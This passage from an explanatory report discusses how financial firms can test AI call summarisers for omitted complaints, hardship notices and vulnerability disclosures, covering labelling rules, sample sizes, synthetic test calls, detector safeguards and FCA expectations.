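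Fewer checks also mean fewer chances of a false alarm. If each check wrongly reports a missing item 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, four checks will flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of sound summaries, and 38 checks will flag 1 − 0.99³⁸, or 32%. The medical pipeline showed a similar pattern. When it flagged notes for missing facts of medium severity as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the sound ones.

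The wording of the list matters, however, because "complaint" is a category, and "Does the summary leave out a complaint?" is still an open-ended question. In the medical study, a judge that scored several general qualities separately had a paired discrimination of only 0.568 on omissions, within the range of the eight simple judges. The four questions are therefore more likely to work if the model applies them to the transcript first. It could quote anything that might be a complaint, such as the remark about call-backs, and a separate check could then look for that remark in the summary.

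Who writes the checklist also matters. When DeLucia and colleagues had models write a checklist for each patient's question, the judges did no better than chance. When clinicians wrote the checklists, the judges' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.93, but the answers counted as correct came from another model applying the same checklists, so the result mainly shows that models apply a given checklist consistently.

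A firm's definitions are also less clear-cut than "contains a double letter". When Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for computer programs from a description, the models added requirements that weren't in the description and rejected most of the correct programs. A model looking for complaints could similarly require the customer to use the word "complaint", though none of the rules described earlier does.

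No public study appears to have tested a four-item list on customer calls. *FECT* (2025) tests LLM judges on contact-centre transcripts, but only on how well they can tell whether claims about the conversations are correct.

A test would need separate results for indirect and explicit remarks. A model should have little trouble quoting a customer who says, "I want to complain." The invented caller's remark about her heating is harder to spot, and the model that makes the list may overlook it for the same reason the summariser did. The remark would then be missing from both the list and the summary, so Summary A would pass the hardship check.

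## How should a firm test a summariser for these omissions?

A firm can measure consequential omissions by having trained people list the remarks that create duties in a sample of calls, working from the recordings, and then checking whether each remark appears in the summary. Someone who reads the summary first will tend to listen for what it contains, so the list has to come first. The test has six steps:

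1. Compliance staff list the triggers, meaning the kinds of remark that create or change a duty, for each country, product and channel.
2. They write labelling rules that say what counts as each trigger, with examples of hard cases.
3. The firm draws a sample of calls without using the summaries to choose them.
4. Two people listen to each call separately, without seeing the summary, and note every trigger with a short quotation and its time in the recording. A third person settles disagreements.
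5. A reviewer looks for each remark in the summary and marks it present, softened or absent.
6. The firm reports recall, here the share of remarks that are present in the summaries, for each trigger and each group of customers.

### Labelling rules for hard cases

The rules need to settle in advance the cases on which careful people would disagree. These invented examples are for a lender with customers in the UK and Australia.

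| What the labeller hears | Suggested label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Twenty minutes on hold, as usual." | Possible complaint | She is dissatisfied, but may not be claiming real inconvenience or expecting a response. |
| "You charged me twice." The agent refunds her and she thanks him. | Complaint and dispute | Fixing the problem during the call does not cancel the complaint. |
| "I don't want to complain, but your mistake cost me £40." | Complaint | She alleges a loss, and the definition does not depend on the word "complaint". |
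| "Money's a bit tight until I'm back at work." | Possible hardship notice | She may mean that she will miss a payment, so someone needs to ask. |
| Her son says, "Mum gets confused by letters now." | Vulnerability disclosure | The circumstance is hers, whoever mentions it. |

Labelling arguable remarks "possible" keeps them in the test without treating them as settled. The firm can then report recall separately for clear and possible cases.

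Each entry should contain one remark. A complaint that the customer repeats four times is one entry. The invented caller's remark about her husband and her heating needs two labels. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 study of AI judges and medical notes, used similar rules to list the facts in each consultation. Every entry contained one fact and a supporting quotation of at most 25 words, and the list had to preserve any ambiguity in what people said.

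#### Measuring agreement

Simple percentages make labellers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two people each mark 4% of calls as complaints, choosing at random. They will agree on about 92% of calls, because both leave most calls unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two labellers agreed on 97% of calls, their kappa would be (0.97 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.61.

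A written rubric can raise agreement between graders considerably. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, pairs of AI models graded how much it would matter if a note got particular details wrong. Without a rubric, they agreed 66% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18. With one, kappa was 0.66. The tests also differed in other ways, as the first used two generations of one model on 171 details and the second used two unrelated models on 683. But when the researchers repeated the first, harder comparison with the rubric, kappa was still 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably explains much of the gain.

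Under the medical rubric, an error was "critical" if the next clinician might act differently because of it, or if it removed a safeguard. An error that only weakened the record was "supporting", and one with no plausible consequence was "peripheral". A firm could ask whether a colleague who had read only the summary would act differently because of an omission. Graders using the medical rubric had to choose the lower grade when unsure, which avoids exaggerating severity, but a lender looking for lost hardship notices has reason to choose the higher one.

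Agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. The rubric also raised the share of details that one of the models graded critical from 51% to 64%.

### Why old notes make a poor answer key

Medical evidence suggests that agents' existing notes may be an unreliable list of what each call contained, although using them would save a lot of listening. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets against the transcripts. All 98 differed from their transcripts in ways that could affect care, averaging 10.7 such differences per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind.

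These figures may be too high, because an AI model did the checking to a strict standard and the notes in one dataset were meant to be brief. Even if the true rates were half as high, the notes would be a poor reference for judging a summariser's output.

The researchers instead had a model list the facts from each transcript without seeing any note. In consultations the researchers had scripted, the model found 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists, plus 13 important ones they had missed. An AI model could therefore be a useful extra labeller for a firm, if people check its quotations and a different model writes the summaries.

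The same instructions worked less well on recorded speech. After a round of corrections, 19 of 57 lists from recorded consultations still had serious faults, compared with 3 of 30 from scripted ones. One cause was that the model presented garbled audio as definite fact. The researchers reduced this to 4 of 57 lists by revising the instructions, removing misleading background information and deleting some disputed entries. A firm should test its instructions on real calls before relying on them.

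Human labellers miss things too, and a majority vote can make this worse. Airbnb took the majority vote of three passes by human graders, and the result still seems to have missed more than a third of the summaries that an expert found incomplete on the customer's issue. If only one of three labellers notices the remark about heating, a vote discards it. It is safer to keep every remark that anyone notes until someone has checked it against the rules.

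A firm can also use two independent labellers to make a rough estimate of how many complaints both missed. If one finds 90 complaints, the other finds 80, and 72 are the same, they have found 98 between them, and the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72, or 100. The true total is probably higher, because a remark that one person misses is often hard for the other to notice.

### Present, softened or absent

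A remark is present if a colleague who reads only the summary would recognise the possible duty and have the details needed to act on it. It is softened if the summary mentions the subject but understates the remark or omits a necessary detail, as "Customer disputes a fee" does by leaving out the month. Otherwise it is absent.

Suppose a set of calls contains 100 complaints, and the summaries keep 84, soften 9 and omit 7. Recall is 84% if softened complaints count as missed and 93% if they count as captured. The firm should publish both figures, along with the number of complaints that appear in free text but not in the complaint field.

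Reviewers need to see the whole summary. In one part of the medical study, a physician reviewed ten possible omissions but saw only an extract of the note for eight. The physician declined to judge two of those eight, saying of one that they would need to see more of the note.

A firm needs to measure recall separately for each trigger because an average can hide the omission of a rare one, as Airbnb's completeness score could. An average can also hide poor results for customers who are older, speak with a particular accent or use English as a second language.

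### How many calls does a test need?

If 4% of calls contain a complaint, a random sample of 500 calls will have about 20. If the summaries include 18 of them, recall is 90%. With so few complaints, though, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the summariser could be omitting anywhere from about 3% to 30% of complaints.

The table assumes that the labellers have found every complaint and that each call with a complaint contains one.

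| Random calls | Complaints | Missed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 2 | Recall between 70% and 97% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 10 | Recall between 83% and 94% |
| 7,500 | 300 | 0 | A miss rate below 1% |
| 11,875 | 475 | 1 | A miss rate below 1% |

The third row comes from calculating the chance of a perfect result if the summariser missed 1% of complaints. For *n* complaints, that chance is 0.99*ⁿ*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. At the same 5% threshold, zero misses in *n* cases is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3/*n*.

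A perfect result on a small sample is weak evidence. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a physician reviewed ten suspected omissions that AI reviewers had rejected and judged that none was real. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong rejections still reached 27.8%.

A good summariser can also fail a demanding test by bad luck. One that misses only 0.2% of complaints has a 45% chance of missing at least one in a sample of 300. The firm should decide beforehand how it will extend the sample if that happens, since testing repeatedly until a sample has no misses would make the result meaningless.

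Testing for rarer triggers takes far more calls. If one call in 200 contains a hardship notice, finding 300 notices would take about 60,000 randomly sampled calls. Results for particular groups are also less certain. A group that makes up a tenth of complainants would supply only about 30 of the 300 complaints, and even if the summariser missed none of those, its true miss rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

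These margins matter because large firms handle so many calls. A million calls at the same 4% rate would contain 40,000 complaints, and a summariser with a 2% miss rate would miss 800 of them.

### Finding more of the rare remarks

A firm can find more complaints for the same amount of listening by searching transcripts for likely complaints and sampling those calls more heavily, which is called enriched sampling. The sample then no longer resembles the firm's calls as a whole, so the firm has to reweight the results.

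Suppose a firm has 100,000 calls and a search flags 10,000 of them as likely to contain a complaint. Labellers listen to 1,000 flagged calls and 2,250 of the other 90,000. Each flagged call in the sample stands for 10 calls, and each unflagged one stands for 40.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the sample | 360 | 10 | 370 |
| Kept in the summaries | 342 | 6 | 348 |
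| Weight | 10 | 40 | |
| Estimated complaints in all calls | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Estimated number kept | 3,420 | 240 | 3,660 |

Weighting lowers recall from 94.1% (348/370) to 91.5% (3,660/4,000). The four misses among unflagged calls represent 160 lost complaints, nearly as many as the 180 represented by the 18 misses among flagged calls.

The sample has almost three times as many complaints as 3,250 random calls would, but the margin of error is only slightly smaller, at about 4 percentage points instead of 5, because the estimate depends heavily on ten complaints in the unflagged group. Enrichment is more useful for collecting examples of each trigger and learning which ones the summariser omits. The firm should not drop the unflagged calls to save time, since they contain the complaints that are hardest to recognise.

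The firm must look for complaints in the calls themselves. If it chooses calls whose summaries mention a complaint, or takes them from a complaints register that staff fill in from summaries, nearly every complaint in the sample will appear in its summary. A summariser that omits half of all complaints could then score close to 100%.

If a firm searches transcripts with the summariser's own model, the model may overlook the same remarks twice. Searching for keywords, using a different model, and looking for customers who called again within a few days would each find different cases. Lin and colleagues ranked the sentences in hospital records with a trained model, which made their whole check 5.6 to 6.7 times cheaper than having an LLM judge score every sentence. A firm could use a similar model to choose calls, as long as it did not train the model only on notes that left out the same remarks.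 Checking complaints that later reached the ombudsman would also help, but would find only customers who persisted.

### Planted remarks, synthetic calls and real calls

To plant an omission, a tester deletes a known fact from a finished summary and sees whether a checker notices the gap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 55 of 126 attempts (44%) to remove a fact completely failed verification, most often because a trace of the fact remained elsewhere or the edited medical note no longer read naturally. Some attempts failed because the target combined several facts, which is another reason to keep one remark per entry. Call summaries are shorter than medical notes and may repeat less, but a tester would still need to check each deletion.

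To test the summariser, the firm has to add a remark to the source and generate a new summary. A tester could insert "I can't pay this and heat the house" into 300 ordinary transcripts, vary its wording and position, and record when the summary omits it. However, the agent in the transcript does not react to the added remark, so the remark may stand out or seem irrelevant in a way a real one would not. Adding text to a transcript also bypasses the speech recogniser. Fox and colleagues played audio to two of the three medical scribes they tested, and a firm could do the same with recorded remarks.

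A firm can also test for unequal treatment by editing the input, as the London study did when it changed the gender in care records. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) changed details such as the agent's name, religion and politeness in contact-centre transcripts. Human reviewers rejected at most 2.5% of edits of any one kind, while an LLM checker rejected up to 20%. To test a summariser, a firm would change the customer's details instead and keep the complaint the same.

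#### Calls written by AI

Synthetic calls avoid privacy problems and can include as many hardship notices as the tester wants, but they tend to be too tidy. *OSynth* (2026), which generates workplace meetings, reports that AI-written transcripts have neat storylines, perfect turn-taking and few topics that are raised and then dropped. The invented caller's three remarks were all raised and then dropped, so a test without such remarks would leave out the hardest cases. People identified the AI-written meetings 79.6% of the time before the researchers refined them and 56.3% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing.

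Simulated customer conversations can sound realistic and still be a poor test set. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small language models on about 88,000 real technical support chats to simulate customers. Volunteers rated the best simulator's conversations almost as realistic as real ones, but a classifier told the two apart with 98% accuracy. The researchers suggest that each conversation can be plausible while the collection as a whole is unrepresentative. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes one way this happens, in which synthetic data overrepresent what is probable at the expense of what is improbable. Odd, indirect complaints are likely to be among the missing cases.

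It helps to start from real complaints. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to companies on the social network X. A simulated customer reveals the details gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The scenarios cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery, but not banking, and most involve major US brands. Each conversation also opens with the complaint, whereas the invented caller rang about something else.

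Testing is also harder because customers disclose information gradually. Ng and colleagues measured this in three AI agents, which had heard, on average, only 19% to 26% of the customer's information when they first offered compensation. If a simulated call ends early, the customer may never make the planned remark about hardship, so testers have to base the answer key on the finished conversation rather than the script.

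#### Calls from real customers

Only a sample of real calls can show how often a summariser omits remarks in practice. But real calls are expensive to label, contain private information and rarely include some triggers. Invented cases are an alternative, though the medical results suggest they can be too easy. Fox and colleagues found verified errors in 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations and in 18.3% of notes from scenarios they had written to contain traps. Scripting may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets differed in other ways and the patients in the recordings were actors.

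A firm can sensibly use planted and synthetic calls to find out what makes the summariser fail, and real calls to estimate how often it fails. A firm that has not yet launched the system can run it on archived recordings.

### The cost of including too much

A summariser that described every call as a complaint would have perfect recall, so the test also needs to count remarks that summaries present as complaints, hardship notices or disputes but the labellers do not.

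If 40,000 of a million calls contained a complaint, and the summariser wrongly reported a complaint in 3% of the other 960,000, it would create 28,800 false complaints. Even if it kept 98% of the real ones, only 58% of the complaints in its summaries would be genuine. At five minutes each, the false complaints would take staff 2,400 hours. Customers may also object if a firm stores a passing remark about their health as a vulnerability when it had no bearing on their needs.

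Longer notes also have a drawback, because a colleague may skim them and miss an important remark. At Airbnb, GPT-4o scored almost the same for completeness as the company's own model, but Wu and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o's notes were about 16% longer relative to the conversation. The extra length is worthwhile if it records a bereavement rather than routine details. A firm should compare recall for each trigger with the length of the notes before it decides.

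### Comparing AI notes with people's notes

Human agents also leave things out of their notes, so a summariser with 90% recall could be better or worse than the notes the firm had before. The firm can compare the two fairly by scoring agents' notes and AI summaries of the same calls against the same answer key, without telling reviewers which are which.

At Airbnb, the AI scored higher than agents on general completeness in all three languages that Wu and colleagues tested, by 0.20 in English, 0.29 in French and 0.25 in Spanish. A firm should therefore not assume that its agents' notes are safer.

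Comparing the AI and the agents on the same calls also makes better use of a small sample. Suppose that, of 300 complaints, the AI misses 12 and the agents miss 30, with 5 missed by both. The AI alone then misses 7 and the agents alone miss 25. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 tests.

Archived calls that already have typed notes are the easiest material to use. If the firm asks agents to write new notes for the test, the agents may take more care than usual. The firm should also test the AI's draft and the version the agent approved separately, because the difference shows how many omissions the agent corrects.

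### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt, template, length limit or speech recogniser can change what the summariser omits, and so can a change meant only to save money. When Airbnb tested a compressed version of its model that needed half as many processors, completeness fell by 1% across 2,500 cases. An even smaller drop in the average could mean that the summariser had lost every hardship notice.

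The firm can keep a set of labelled calls, run them through the summariser after each change, and compare the results remark by remark. It also needs new calls from time to time, because staff who keep adjusting the prompt to pass the same test may improve it only for those calls. Running each transcript several times will show which remarks appear in some summaries but not others.

Suppliers may change a product without telling the firm. Fox and colleagues tested three medical scribe products but were given no version number for any of them, so they could identify each product only by the dates on which they collected its notes. A firm should therefore record the date of every test and repeat its tests on a schedule, even if it has changed nothing itself.

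## What safeguards limit the harm when a summary leaves something out?

The most useful safeguards give complaints and signs of hardship a second way to reach the right team if the summary omits them. Software can search the conversation separately, or the firm can ask the agent or the customer. Other safeguards help staff find omissions later and correct the record.

A safeguard adds little if it misses the same remarks as the summariser. Suppose customers make 1,000 consequential remarks, the summariser omits 80, and a separate detector finds 900 of the 1,000. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, the detector will miss about 8 of the 80. If both tend to miss indirect remarks, the detector might miss 40 of the 80 and still find 900 overall. A firm should therefore measure how many of the omitted remarks a safeguard recovers.

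The table shows how seven safeguards might handle the three remarks that Summary A omits. The entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, not test results.

| Safeguard | Missed call-backs | Bereavement and heating | March fee | When it fails along with the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | Possibly | Bereavement probably, hardship possibly | Probably | The transcript is wrong, or both models miss a hint |
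| Required fields | Possibly | Bereavement probably, hardship possibly | Probably | One model writes the note and fills in the fields |
| Links to the recording | No | No | No | The note has no sentence to carry the link |
| Agent's confirmation | If the agent noticed and is willing to record it | If the agent noticed | If the agent noticed | The agent passed over the remark, so the call barely discussed it |
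| Customer's confirmation | Probably, if she replies | Less likely, as she may not want to repeat it | Probably, if she replies | She assumes the firm has noted everything |
| Sampling of calls | Only if her call is in the sample | Same | Same | Reviewers choose calls by their summaries |
| Keeping the recording | Only if someone goes back to it | Same | Same | Nothing prompts anyone to listen |

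### Searching the conversation separately

A detector checks the transcript or recording independently of the summary. It searches for a short list of things, such as complaints and hardship notices, and sends any it finds straight to the team responsible. The complaints team would then hear about the missed call-backs even if Summary A still left them out.

The AI tool that the FCA commended in its 2025 review of vulnerable customers was a detector of this kind. According to the law firm Linklaters, the tool checked call recordings to see whether customers had mentioned signs of vulnerability. The FCA commended the practice without approving a product, and its review gives no error rate for the tool. Suppliers can overstate this commendation. For example, *FCA best practice*, an article by Voyc, which sells detection software, has a section headed "Why the FCA sees AI as best practice".

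A detector that uses the summariser's transcript will inherit the transcript's errors. If the speech recogniser drops "not" from "that fee was not mine", neither system can find the dispute. A different language model would not help, but a second speech recogniser might. The detector could also analyse the audio for signs that a transcript lacks, such as a customer starting to cry.

### NatWest's triage agent

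NatWest has built a system that classifies the conversation itself. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that chats with customers who report a payment problem. It asks questions, summarises the key facts and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so the bank can send it to the right team. The agent uses an existing LLM with prompts that set out its role, the order of its questions, the bank's policies and what it must not do.

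A second AI agent checks for reasons to end the automated chat, including signs of vulnerability, and can direct the customer to a specialist team's phone line. Other controls block harmful content, attempts to manipulate the agent and messages not in English.

The researchers had no labelled chats to test the agent on, so they simulated customers:

1. They matched transcripts of past phone calls with records of the cases and transactions.
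2. They used each transcript, with details of the customer and the transaction, to instruct an LLM to play that customer.
3. The simulated customer chatted with the triage agent.
4. They compared the agent's classification with the outcome of the original case.

Across about 3,000 such cases, the agent classified more accurately than the bank's old phone menu, whichever of the five tested models it used. The gain ranged from 20.0% with Claude Sonnet 3 to 30.6% with GPT-5. When the bank's experts played the customer, the gain was 16.0%.

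The paper reports these as relative gains and does not give the accuracy itself. If the phone menu had been right 60% of the time, a relative gain of 30.6% would raise accuracy to 78%, but if it had been right 40% of the time, accuracy would rise only to 52%. The test also treats past outcomes as correct, so the agent would be marked wrong for recognising a dispute that staff had misclassified. *Helping Customers in Distress* calls the agent "deployed" but gives no results from live chats.

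Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for detecting vulnerability and other reasons to hand a customer over, so the system made most of the necessary hand-offs and few unnecessary ones. They measured precision and recall with a set of trigger phrases, which are easier to detect than a passing remark in a long call. "My husband died" could well be such a phrase, but "I can't cover both this and the heating" is a less obvious one.

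If the invented caller had typed her three remarks into this chat, the agent would probably have classified the fee as a dispute, and the bereavement might have led to a hand-off. The missed call-backs fit none of its categories. Each case also gets only one classification, which is enough to choose a team but not to cover a call that involves several duties. A detector for call records should answer a separate yes-or-no question about each duty.

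Unlike any detector that runs after the call, the agent can ask what the customer means. A question such as "Are you worried about missing a payment?" might have settled whether the heating remark was a hardship notice.

The same study gives a reason to be careful about automating the search for complaints. An LLM judge agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and the quality of the closing summary, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and the potential to frustrate the customer. These were yes-or-no ratings, so two raters answering at random would have agreed half the time. Many indirect complaints are emotionally nuanced, and the researchers suggest that people may need to review such cases.

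### Required fields and links to the recording

A firm can require the summariser to fill in a field for each duty, with a quotation from the call. For the invented call, the completed fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Possible | "That's the third time nobody's rung me back." |
| Vulnerability | Bereavement | "Since my husband died..." |
| Hardship notice | Possible | "I can't cover both this and the heating." |
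| Dispute | Fee in March | "That fee in March wasn't mine." |

Software can check that each quotation appears in the transcript, and a colleague can judge the entry without listening to the whole call. The fields also solve the problem of remarks left unlabelled in free text, provided each field alerts the right team.

If the summariser finds nothing, it has to write "none found". Someone can check that entry against the call, but it has no quotation to support it. It may do more harm than a blank field, because a colleague could assume from it that a person had looked. One remedy would be to make the summariser quote the closest remark it considered and explain why it did not count. For example, "Complaint: none found. Closest remark: 'That's the third time nobody's rung me back.'" would let the agent spot the mistake at once.

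Fields should work best against omissions caused by the template. They will help less with remarks the model fails to recognise, because the same model fills in the fields. In the closest evidence, a prompt that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues aimed at known gaps raised coverage only slightly.

Linking each sentence of a summary to the matching moment in the recording makes it quicker to check. This would help when the summary softens a remark. A colleague who clicked on "Customer gave feedback about call-backs" would hear what the caller actually said, and a link from "Customer disputes a fee" would lead to the mention of the month. But every link in Summary A would lead to the security check or the payment date, because the summary has no sentence about the other remarks.

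Links can be more useful when they run from the transcript to the summary. The software could grey out the transcript passages that the summary draws on, leaving the rest for the agent to skim. The rest would include greetings and small talk as well as the caller's three remarks. CARE does something similar with medical records, and both approaches leave a lot to read when the summary is short and the source is long.

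### Asking the agent and the customer

The agent heard the call, so a mistake in the transcript or the model won't necessarily affect the agent's answer. But the agent may have missed the same remarks as the summariser, or may prefer not to record a complaint.

A firm could ask the agent four quick questions before showing the draft summary: did the customer express dissatisfaction, mention trouble paying, mention a difficult circumstance, or challenge a charge? Reading the draft first may affect what the agent remembers, as the earlier experiments on AI summaries suggest. If the agent's answers differ from the detector's, someone else can listen to that part of the call.

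The customer knows best what she meant, so the firm could ask her to check the summary. The agent could read the main points back before ending the call and ask, "Is there anything else you'd like us to look into?" The firm could also send her a short written summary with an easy way to correct it. These checks can catch an omission even if the agent, the speech recogniser and the model all missed it.

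For an American customer, the message could also explain where to send a written notice about a disputed credit card charge.

Many customers will not reply, however, and those in difficulty may be the least likely to. In the FCA's consumer research, only 4 in 10 people with characteristics of vulnerability had told any financial firm about their circumstances, and 19% felt their provider had encouraged them to. A customer who found it hard to mention her husband's death once may not correct a message that leaves it out. A written summary can also put a customer in danger if an abuser sees a text message that mentions domestic abuse, so the firm needs to ask the customer how and where to send it.

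Silence from the customer should therefore not count as confirmation that the summary is complete.

### Sampling calls and keeping the recordings

Regular sampling is meant to find faults that affect many customers, and will rarely recover a particular remark. If reviewers listen to 1% of calls, there is a 1% chance that someone will hear the invented caller's. *FCA consumer understanding*, the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars' account of the regulator's work on how well customers understand their products, lists call listening and chat transcripts among the sources that good firms analyse. The FCA has also criticised firms for relying on readily available data, such as whether staff followed the firm's process on calls, a measure on which Summary A would do well.

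Random sampling can be slow to reveal that a summariser is omitting a rare kind of remark. Suppose a new prompt makes it omit every mention of bereavement, which comes up in one call in 200. If the firm reviews a random 100 of its 10,000 calls each month, the chance that a month's sample includes at least one such call is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. Testing the new prompt on a fixed set of labelled calls that includes bereavements would reveal the fault on the day of the change.

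No one can correct an omission once the firm has deleted the only record of what the customer said. One National Australia Bank customer waited more than five years for a reply. If that customer had given notice in a passing remark on the phone, and the bank had deleted its recordings after a year, it would have had no way to check what the customer said.

If a firm saves storage by keeping only the calls its detector flagged, it deletes the recordings that could show what the detector missed. Keeping transcripts instead of audio has a similar weakness, because the transcription may have dropped a word such as "not".

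After finding an omission, the firm has to correct the complaints register and any later summaries based on the note. Adding a dated correction alongside the original would let an investigator see when the firm learned of the omitted remark.

Even a complete record helps only if people use it. The FCA found that call handlers at some firms did not check what their systems already held about a customer's circumstances, so some customers missed out on support. *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (Tuahene, 2026) reports a similar finding from a later review. When the regulator asked firms how they adapted products and services for vulnerable customers, many described how they identified those customers instead.

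### What the FCA and the ombudsman expect

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples.

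EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples create no new requirements. They cover testing results across customer groups and making clear who is responsible. For a summariser, that would mean checking whether it omits more remarks from some groups than others, and naming someone who has to act if it does.

Firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others, so a bank could not blame a supplier's template for leaving out complaints. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on AI suppliers.

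In a speech on the same day, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses. A fault that removed hundreds of hardship notices might qualify, but a firm would struggle to report it without a safeguard that could detect it. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a guide from another law firm, warns of enforcement if AI used in complaints handling leads to systematically poor outcomes for consumers.

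The FCA is looking separately at AI agents that deal with customers directly. In November 2026, its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop AI agents for financial services.

In its February response to an FCA review of AI in retail finance, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) warned that rigid or opaque algorithms could filter out "complex or non‑standard vulnerabilities". It wants the FCA to ask firms for evidence that automated triage identifies and supports vulnerable customers, and to clarify what records firms should keep and how customers can reach a person. Harris (2026), the ombudsman's chief operating officer, repeated the warning in March in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*. Both statements concern systems that sort cases or analyse customers' mood, but a summariser that feeds such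 a system could cause the same harm.

The ombudsman also reported very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This is weak evidence that summaries are working well, because a customer whose remark was left out would have no way of knowing that a summariser was involved and would probably complain that the firm had ignored her.

Customers' use of AI to write complaints may make omissions more likely. The Financial Ombudsman Service has seen long, unfocused submissions written with AI, and firms have told it that they receive them too. Firms have more reason to summarise a long letter, but checking the summary against it also takes more work.

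### Privacy, false alarms and cost

A detector that searches every call for signs of illness, debt or bereavement collects sensitive information about people who rang about something else. UK data protection law requires extra justification for using health information and bars firms from keeping personal data longer than necessary. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, notes that people must be told about profiling and automated decision-making, particularly where it has legal or significant effects. An announcement that "we record calls for training" may not prepare customers for software that looks for signs of vulnerability.

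Data protection law can support recording more as well as recording less. McGachie and Neil (2025), lawyers at DLA Piper, list accuracy and fairness among the principles that apply to firms' use of AI. A note that wrongly describes a customer as vulnerable is inaccurate, and an account history that omits her complaint arguably is too. Firms can reduce the conflict by recording what the customer needs instead of everything she disclosed. "Recently bereaved, may struggle with payments" would be enough for the hardship team.

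Customers may also dislike being labelled "vulnerable", even when the label is correct. *Vulnerable customers*, an article by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, describes research in which people felt embarrassed to discuss their circumstances or feared getting a worse deal. It adds that the FCA wants firms to make disclosure easier without necessarily using the word "vulnerable". A firm could mark an AI finding as "possible" until a person has checked it, set a date to review it, and keep it from staff who decide prices or credit limits.

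False alarms are a practical objection to detectors, because staff who see too many may start to dismiss every alert. Even a detector with NatWest's figures could raise many. Suppose half of the test phrases called for a hand-off, and precision and recall were both 90%. The system would have wrongly flagged 10% of the other phrases. If only 200 of 10,000 live chats called for a hand-off, a system with the same error rates would give 180 correct alerts and 980 false ones, so about one alert in six would be right. Quoting the relevant part of the chat in each alert would let staff dismiss most of the false ones in seconds.

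Safeguards also take up some of the time summaries save. The figures below are invented to show the scale. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 calls and AI notes save two minutes on each, about 3,333 hours in total.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent answers four questions | 10 seconds on every call | 278 hours |
| Staff review the detector's alerts | 5% of calls, 3 minutes each | 250 hours |
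| Reviewers listen to a sample | 1% of calls, 10 minutes each | 167 hours |
| Total | | 695 hours |

On these assumptions, the firm would keep about four-fifths of the saving. If the detector flagged 30% of calls instead of 5%, reviewing the alerts would take 1,500 hours, and the safeguards together would use more than half of the saving.
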